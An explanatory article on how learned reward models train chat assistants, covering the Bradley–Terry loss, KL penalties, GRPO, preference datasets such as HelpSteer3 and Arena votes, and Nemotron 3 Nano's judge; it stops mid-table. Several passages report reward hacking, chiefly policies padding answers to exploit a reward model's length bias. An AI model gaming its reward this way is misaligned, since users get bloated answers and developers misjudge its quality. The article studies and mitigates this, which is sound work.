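# Reward models as a training signal for helpfulness: datasets, RewardBench scores and over-optimisation

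## How a learned reward model scores answers during training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models late in training. The assistant's language model writes answers, the reward model gives each answer a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine learning.

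The training algorithm has almost no information about an answer's quality apart from the reward model's score, so the assistant can learn persistent behaviours from the reward model's mistakes.

### Why helpfulness needs a learned reward

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer, and for some tasks a short program can compute it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, use a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Their program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is 117, the correct count, and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same rule as a formula for any question with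 a reference answer. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and for code, unit tests can provide it.

Now suppose that a user wants a letter telling a landlord that they will move out early. There is no reference letter to compare an answer with. Two good letters might not share a sentence, and the difference between a good one and a mediocre one (the tone, the length, whether it mentions the notice period) depends on a reader's judgment. Programs can check some parts of an answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses them to verify instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", but an answer can follow that instruction and still be useless.

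People who couldn't write a complete test for a good letter can usually say which of two letters they prefer, and RLHF relies on this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. Every score is then an estimate, so a reward model can be somewhat wrong about any answer. A program that checks whether an answer equals 117 fails only in unusual cases, such as when it can't read the answer's format.

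### The steps of the pipeline

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three main steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then train it further on prompts paired with good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the first version of the policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

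The starting policy matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces. In a toy task, Clay and colleagues gave models a reward of 1 for producing a particular line from a film and 0 for anything else. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the line with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. They also tried a graded reward, which rose as the output came closer to the target, and concluded that a dense and correct reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. A learned reward model also gives graded scores, which is an advantage over a bare 1 or 0, but those scores may be incorrect.

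The developers then collect preference pairs. For each prompt, they gather two answers, often from different models, and an annotator marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Although RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the annotator is sometimes a model. For example, one of the training sets that Malik and colleagues use contains 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

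The developers then build the reward model, usually by copying the fine-tuned language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They train this copy on the preference pairs, traditionally in one pass to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helps.

The last step is a loop. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model gives each finished answer a single score, without indicating which sentences raised or lowered it. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights slightly, making answers that scored better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. The updated policy writes new answers, and the loop repeats. In the simplest version, the annotators take no part in the loop, and as the policy changes, its answers become less and less like the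 ones the annotators compared.

### The Bradley–Terry probability and its loss

Annotators supply comparisons, but the loop needs a score for a single answer. Most reward models bridge the gap with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

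$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82.

To fit the scores, the developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

$$L = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

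If the annotator chose the answer with score 2.0, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is about 1.70. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 in both cases. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, in proportion to the probability that the formula gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the weights most.

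Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no fixed zero. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 0.82, and so do −4.0 and −5.5. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore does not mean that an answer is good, because it may be the better of two bad ones. The loss also does not guarantee that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another.

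The formula also assumes that a single score per answer can capture annotators' preferences. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.82, and B to C with the same probability, the scores imply that they prefer A to C with probability 0.95. No set of scores can represent a group that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The score difference is zero both when annotators split evenly because they want different things and when none of them can tell the two answers apart.

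### Scalar and generative reward models

This kind of model, called a scalar reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number with no explanation. Scoring an answer takes a single pass through the network, which matters when a training run has to score a very large number of answers.

A generative reward model, also called a judge, is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. The developer describes what counts as a good answer in the judge's prompt, and can change the standard by rewriting that description. For instance, the developer can add a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the specific prompt being answered. The developer can also read the judge's reasoning, although it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Each verdict takes more computation because the judge generates it word by word.

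Developers must also convert the judge's text into a number. Malik and colleagues tested judges by asking them either to pick the best of four answers or to rate one answer at a time. A rating can be used directly as a reward, but ratings on a short scale produce many ties. Picking the best of four only ranks the answers, so the developer needs another rule to turn the ranking into rewards.

Neither type is clearly more accurate. In Malik and colleagues' results, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters ranks first, a judge with 72 billion ranks second, and the two types are mixed throughout the rest of the top models.

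### Turning scores into better answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, which is why Malik and colleagues class best-of-N as a way to use more computation at inference time. It requires generating N answers for every one the user reads. In a related method, rejection sampling, developers use the top-ranked answers for another round of fine-tuning.

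Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and so it can carry the policy a long way from where it started. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ, in units called nats. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. A divergence of 0 means that the two distributions are identical. At 1 nat, the policy's own answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Malik and colleagues set β to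 0.05 in their main reinforcement learning runs, so a divergence of 10 nats lowered the reward by half a point.

According to Clay and colleagues, the penalty preserves fluent language and helps to prevent the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that it keeps the policy close to the training distribution, where there is more reason to trust the scores. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for 10 nats of real improvement as for 10 nats of movement towards answers that the reward model overrates.

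The KL penalty also restrains training less than it may appear to. If training reached the exact optimum, each answer's probability would be its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two equally likely answers score 2.0 and 0.5, then with β = 1 the first ends up about 4.5 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.05, the factor is e^30, roughly ten trillion. Real runs stop far short of the optimum, so the result depends on the length of the run as well as on β.

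The classic algorithm for updating the policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the policy's expected reward. In its simplest form, the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. PPO also clips each update. For example, if the clipping limit is 20% and a word in such an answer had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it, raising that probability above 0.12 does not improve the training objective any further.

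Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the clipping but drops the value network. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it to reduce the resources needed to train a mathematics model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the value network's prediction. In the version given in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3. The squared deviations are 4, 1, 0 and 9, with an average of 3.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.87.

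| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.60 |

The policy becomes more likely to write the fourth answer and less likely to write the first two, while the third has no effect. Adding a constant to all four rewards would cancel out, so GRPO works well with scores that have no fixed zero. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes such a setup, in which a small reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss supplies the rewards for GRPO on free-form answers.

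Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of magnifying small differences between rewards. Rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 give the same four advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. With a verifiable reward, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no spread, so it gives no training signal. Scores from a scalar reward model almost never tie exactly, so nearly every group updates the policy, even when the differences between its scores are noise.

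Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In its Bradley–Terry loss, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

### When the score and the quality come apart

The training algorithm maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the answer quality developers care about. The score matches that quality best on answers like those in the preference data. Early in training, the proxy reward and true quality usually rise together. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality falls. To detect it, researchers need a second measure of quality. Because fresh human judgments are expensive, many experiments use a gold evaluator, a stronger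 or separate judge whose verdicts are treated as the truth. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of giving better answers, such as padding every answer because the reward model scores long answers too highly. Verifiable rewards have such flaws too. In the film-line task, a model could earn its reward by rambling until the line appeared, so Clay and colleagues added a length penalty to prevent this.

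## HelpSteer3 and other datasets that define helpfulness

A reward model learns what "helpful" means from its preference pairs, so the people who choose the prompts, recruit the annotators and write their instructions decide what the assistant is later rewarded for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes those decisions in enough detail to follow a record from the annotators to the training loss. The dataset, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, contains 40,476 human-labelled comparisons.

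### Who labelled the answers, and by what rules

The prompts come from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat-1M. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The 17 models were all popular in August 2024 and ranged in size from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to Nemotron 4 with 340 billion.

| Subset | Comparisons | Requirement for annotators | Extra length of preferred answers |
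| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | 8.7% |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 3.6% |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, though 85% of the general pool was in the United States, Britain and Canada. The contractor Scale AI managed the annotators for the three English subsets, and a second company, Translated, managed the multilingual ones.

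Annotators could search the web but not use language models. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. An answer earned a 5 for helpfulness if it was "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" and left out unnecessary information. They then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators had to prefer one answer or declare both invalid, and then justify the choice in a sentence or two.

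The instructions put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Verbosity was supposed to matter only when annotators considered two answers otherwise equal, and then they were to lean slightly towards the shorter one. They had to weigh errors by their consequences rather than count them. For example, if a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets both right.

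Annotators also skipped whole classes of prompts, including requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. One of NVIDIA's examples is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed. A reward model trained on this data has to extrapolate from other topics to rank answers to such a question.

### From several opinions to one training target

Three to five people labelled each comparison independently. The team discarded a comparison if anyone had called both answers invalid. Otherwise it kept the three labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, from labels of 2, 2, 3 and −1, the team would keep 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.33 and round to 2. The record would then list the second answer as chosen, the first as rejected, and a preference strength of 2.

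A comparison is excluded if even its three closest labels span more than two points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced these rules for an earlier dataset, gives the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3. Comparisons whose labels average close to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, stay in the public release but are not used for training.

The strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3, multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss:

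$$L = -m \log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

If the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher than the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.20, and a strength of 2 doubles it to 0.40. This has the same effect as including the pair in the training data twice.

NVIDIA reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the finished dataset, which is very high agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that agreement probably comes from the filtering. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues measured 0.49 before filtering, 0.84 after removing outliers and contested comparisons, and 0.88 after dropping the near-zero averages. The reward model is therefore not trained on the cases where careful people disagreed, but it will later score the policy's responses to prompts of that kind.

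### A small preference for length, amplified

Wang and colleagues trained their scalar reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their two headline results come from different reward models. The model trained on the multilingual subset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. The model trained on the three English subsets scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct answers to hard problems. A model trained on all the subsets scored lower on both benchmarks, with 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

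Style explains much of the difference. RM-Bench has an easy setting, in which the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and a hard setting, in which the wrong answer is. The English model scores 92.1% on easy pairs and 71.1% on hard ones, while the multilingual model scores 86.5% and 80.0%. When both answers are concise, the English model picks the correct one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When only the wrong answer is lengthened, those rates fall to 59.8% and 78.3%.

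The team then used each reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also used a third reward model, which NVIDIA had built from the HelpSteer2 data and which scores only 70.7% on RM-Bench. The first three rows below are chat-quality benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers.

| | Before training | English reward model | Multilingual reward model | HelpSteer2 reward model |
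| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT Bench | 8.29 | 9.24 | 8.81 | 9.04 |
| Arena Hard | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
| WildBench | 52.5 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| Characters per answer on Arena Hard | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 | 3,558 |

Training with the English reward model produced the largest gains and more than tripled the length of the answers. In that reward model's training data, preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones. Longer answers kept scoring higher, so reinforcement learning lengthened them far beyond the difference annotators had rewarded. When asked for a folk melody in a text-based music notation, the trained model wrote the melody and added a guide to the notation, a list of software for playing it and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that such answers are useful to beginners, who can skip what they don't need, but concede that not every user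 will want them.

This happened even though the instructions told annotators to break ties in favour of brevity. A plausible explanation is that longer answers more often contained everything the user asked for, so annotators who were judging completeness chose them, and the reward model learned to treat length as a sign of quality. It is hard to say how much the policy improved, since the graders may also favour longer answers. Length cannot explain all of the gain, though, because the HelpSteer2 reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 18 points with answers only 18% longer.

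In the same table, the multilingual reward model has the best RM-Bench result of the three but gave the smallest improvement on every chat benchmark, so a higher reward model score may not mean a better policy. The comparison is confounded, because each run used the prompts of its own reward model's training set and the runs differed in length. The policy trained with the English reward model collapsed at around step 140 at the learning rate used for the other two policies, and the team had to lower the rate.

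### The datasets HelpSteer3 grew out of

NVIDIA's strict rules address complaints about earlier data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from April 2022, was among the first preference datasets for general chat. Crowd workers compared answers to mostly simple English prompts, with little quality control, and the answers came from a few models that are weak by later standards. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reward models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama got at most 60% of a set of difficult chat comparisons right when trained on HH-RLHF (guessing gives 50%) and over 80% when trained on HelpSteer2.

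UltraFeedback, from October 2023, used GPT-4 instead of crowd workers, so "helpful" meant whatever GPT-4 rated more highly. Wang and colleagues regard GPT-4's labels as better than careless human ones but limited by the model's accuracy, and they note that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict commercial use of such labels.

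NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, released a month later, again used human annotators, who had to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could join. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 collected ratings of single answers, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* added direct comparisons of the same answers in October 2024. The comparisons captured information that the ratings missed, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. They also chose the second answer more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%). Wang and colleagues could not tell whether stronger models had written the second answer more often or whether people favour what they have just read.

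### Votes from the people who asked

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects votes from visitors to its website without giving them annotation guidelines. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) pooled two of Arena's public releases, covering parts of 2024 and 2025, and kept 128,317 votes on English conversations. About 17% of these were ties, and 15% were "both bad".

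In these data, "helpful" means whatever the person who asked liked better. That person knows what they wanted, while a hired annotator has to guess. But each prompt gets only one vote, so there is no second vote to check it against. *Search Arena* (2025) offers a rough check, using votes from a related platform for models that search the web. Three experts reviewed 100 of these votes and, leaving out ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The remaining disagreement must come partly from noise and partly from intentions that only the user knew.

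Users also differ in what they value in an answer. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model grade each answer's accuracy, then fitted a statistical model of how users choose. Accuracy was the most valued attribute on average, but users varied widely in how much they cared about it. The researchers then simulated a system that picks among ten models' answers. Given only the prompt, its picks had a predicted win rate of 54% against always using the single best model. Adding information about the user's tastes raised that to 65%. Likewise, a reward model that reads only a prompt and an answer can learn the average taste but nothing about the person asking.

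Formatting is linked to winning votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. After accounting for which model wrote each answer, they found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when they controlled for other formatting, and 11% when they also controlled for length and language. They could not establish that the bold text caused the votes. Bold, lists and length tend to occur together, and a longer answer may simply be more complete. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the study did not show that the adjusted ranking was a better guide to capability.

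How strongly voters favour longer answers varies by platform. *SciArena* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry coefficients for length, which are 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.33 for Search Arena and 0.141 for SciArena, a platform for questions about scientific literature. SciArena's coefficient may be lower because it converts all answers to a standard format before voting, though its questions also differ from those on the other platforms.

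Neither Fradkin and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues measured bias towards answers that agree with the user. There is reason to expect more of this bias in Arena votes than in HelpSteer3. Arena visitors who share an opinion or a draft judge the answers themselves and may well vote for the more flattering one, whereas HelpSteer3 annotators judge answers to someone else, under instructions that generally favour the answer that corrects a false premise. The size of the difference is unknown.

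### Curating millions of pairs by machine

Unlike NVIDIA, the Chinese company Skywork AI collected almost no new answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to work out which labels to trust.

The team began with eight rounds of joint work by people and language models. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Annotators could use these notes, search engines and other language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model, looked for human-labelled pairs that it ranked wrongly, and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each mistake. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with comparable human decisions in the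 prompt as examples. This stage yielded about a million pairs.

After that, no people were involved. A pair kept its public label if the reward model agreed with it, and language models labelled the rest. The team also trained a second reward model on only the human-verified labels and used it as a further filter. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained.

Experiments on an early round suggest that the human work mattered most, and that its effect depended heavily on how it was done. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. Giving those people the notes raised it by 1.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1. HelpSteer3's annotators were not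 allowed to use language models, which were part of Skywork's most successful procedure, though the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the search engines.

In a preliminary version of the dataset, training on 12 million extra pairs with their original labels did not improve on the starting model. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs made them useful for training, which implies that many public labels are backwards. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter scalar models. It still scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. One weakness of the automatic stage is that a pair passes without human review if its public label and the reward models share a bias.

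### Helpfulness against harmlessness

NVIDIA avoided the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by removing unsafe prompts. HH-RLHF contains that conflict by design, because one part is labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on each part and on both together. They used six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three random seeds for each combination of model and training data, for a total of 54 reward models. The table gives average accuracy on three kinds of test comparison.

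| Preferred behaviour | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a harmless prompt that sounds alarming | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Refuse a harmful prompt from the same test | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |

Each specialised model has learned little more than a general leaning towards answering or refusing. The mixed models fall in between. Tanwar and Atanasova also calculated retention, which is the share of comparisons the mixed model got right out of those that at least one specialised model got right. Retention averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Neither average is far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

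To find a cause, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons tied to only one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

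They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one and checked whether the two transplants changed accuracy in the same direction. Scores range from 1 (always the same direction) to −1 (always opposite directions). The score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which supports the idea that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. The score on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, which provides little evidence either way.

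It is unclear whether the conflict persists in reward models as large as those developers use. On held-out HH-RLHF data, the mixed SmolLM2 models trailed the average of the two specialised ones by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models show no such narrowing of the gap as size increases.

### What written critiques add to a label

A preference label records which answer won but not why. This is a particular problem for generative reward models, because a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time even if its reasoning is nonsense, and training on labels alone rewards that reasoning when the choice is right. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with 12,000 HelpSteer3 examples that include human critiques, alongside 48,000 pairs that have only labels.

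Their method trains a helper model to list the key points that a sound critique of two given answers should cover. A second helper checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the respective counts, the critique's quality is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give a score of 6/9, or 0.67. A judge gets 0 for picking the wrong answer, however good its critique, and 1 plus a multiple of q for picking the right one, so sound reasoning scores higher than a lucky guess. The helper that writes the lists keeps learning during training, which extends the standard to pairs that no person has critiqued. Neither helper is needed after training.

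With Gemma3-12B as the judge, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for training on labels alone. The reward for critique quality also reduced the share of the judge's correct verdicts that rested on critiques whose main arguments didn't match the human ones, from 25.8% to 17.1%.

Li and colleagues also used the judges to train a small policy for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. The label-only judge raised the policy's Arena-Hard v2 score from 15.2 to 19.2 but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that programs can check, from 84.8 to 83.7. The *EnGRICH* judge raised them to 21.4 and 87.1. It is less clear how much the human critics contributed to this, because a much stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned their critiques into lists of key points and labelled the examples for the checking helper. Performance fell when Li and colleagues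 used fewer human critiques, but this also cut Qwen3.7-Max's contribution.

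## Learned rewards in the late training of Nemotron 3 and Rufus-Air

In December 2025 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano, an open assistant whose reward model was trained partly on HelpSteer3. NVIDIA's paper *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the reward formulas, so a reader can calculate the reward a given answer would have received. In September 2026 Amazon published a similarly detailed recipe for Rufus-Air, which was trained with a much smaller reward model from another company. The two companies also used learned rewards at different points in training.

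### Training the judge

Nano has 31.6 billion parameters and uses about a tenth of them for each token. NVIDIA built its generative reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA chose a generative reward model because recent studies had found that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, which lowers the risk of reward hacking.

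The judge reads the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate answers. It writes about the answers' strengths and weaknesses, then scores each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The ranking scale has no midpoint, just as the scale used by HelpSteer3's annotators had no zero.

The training data include HelpSteer3, a synthetic set of safety examples, and Arena votes that may be used commercially. NVIDIA added a copy of each comparison with the two answers swapped, so the judge would not learn to favour one position.

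NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO. For each comparison the judge writes eight verdicts, and each verdict earns the reward

$$R = -C_1 I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - C_2 |P_r - G_r|$$

Here P is a number from the judge and G is the corresponding label. The subscripts h1 and h2 refer to the two helpfulness scores, and r refers to the ranking. I_format is 1 if the verdict breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA set the weights C₁ and C₂ to 10 and 1.

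If the labels are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge writes 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, the verdict loses one point for the second score and one for the ranking, so R is −2. A verdict that matches every label earns 0. Breaking the format subtracts 10 points, while wrong numbers subtract at most 13.

This reward does not depend on the quality of the judge's reasoning, and neither does the label-only training that Li and colleagues tried to improve on. The judge is less likely to be rewarded for a lucky guess here, though, because a random guess matches all three numbers only once in 150 attempts.

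Accuracy on JudgeBench and RM-Bench rose steadily over about 800 training steps. It also rose on NVIDIA's internal validation set, but stayed in the low to mid 60s per cent. The judge used to train Nano therefore still failed to match about a third of those labels.

### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

Nano generates 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons per prompt, or 15,360 per training step with a batch of 128 prompts, and the judge has to reason through each one. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle, so the judge compares answer 1 with answer 2, answer 2 with answer 3, and so on, ending with answer 16 and answer 1. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step.

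Each answer is compared twice, once in first position and once in second, so if the judge tends to favour the first answer, every answer benefits once. An answer's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

Helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 often tie, and NVIDIA uses the ranking s_r to break ties:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first answer rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5. Because rankings are whole numbers, the adjustment always separates tied answers. It can leave them further apart than answers that started with different scores. With the same ranking of 2, answers that scored 4 and 3 would stay one point apart, while the tied answers end up three points apart.

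Comparing answers in a circle saves computation, but each reward rests on only two verdicts. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model of similar size that soon followed *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) otherwise keeps Nano's method of turning verdicts into rewards. It also measures the model before and after RLHF on Arena-Hard v2, in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts and creative writing tasks.

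| Training from the same checkpoint | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| 100 steps of RLHF | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| 160 steps of RLHF | 80.7 | 71.2 |

Most of the gain came within the first 100 steps. Nano scored 72.1 on the hard prompts and 63.2 on creative writing, for an average of 67.7, compared with 57.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. That comparison reflects the models' whole training, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of RLHF.

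### Controlling length within a group

When NVIDIA trained Nano on the base reward alone, its responses quickly grew longer. NVIDIA argues that this was not reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the reasoning that Nano generates before its final answer, and the judge is given only the final answer. In NVIDIA's view, Nano was using more computation to produce answers that scored better, as DeepSeek had observed in its own reasoning models. NVIDIA still wanted to stop the growth, because most chat prompts don't need long reasoning.

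The argument does rule out the possibility that the judge rewarded the reasoning itself, since the judge never saw it. But longer reasoning could also help a policy find answers that the judge overrates, so a rising score does not show that the answers improved. NVIDIA also says only that the growth came "mostly" from reasoning, and its remedy penalises long final answers as strongly as long reasoning.

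In other training runs, the reward clearly favoured long answers. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's work on a language model for internal use. Direct preference optimisation lengthened the model's average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian-language version of Arena-Hard. With GRPO, the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards long answers until the team added a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. The length penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the answer's length relative to a Qwen model's answer to the same prompt.

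NVIDIA compares each response with the other 15 to the same prompt. If ℓ is the length of a response's reasoning, its length weight is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The shortest reasoning in the group gets a weight of 1 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the base reward. The following example uses four responses instead of 16.

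| Response | Reasoning tokens | Base reward | Length adjustment | Adjusted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 3.0 | +0.25 | 3.25 |
| B | 1,400 | 4.5 | +0.15 | 4.65 |
| C | 2,600 | 4.0 | −0.15 | 3.85 |
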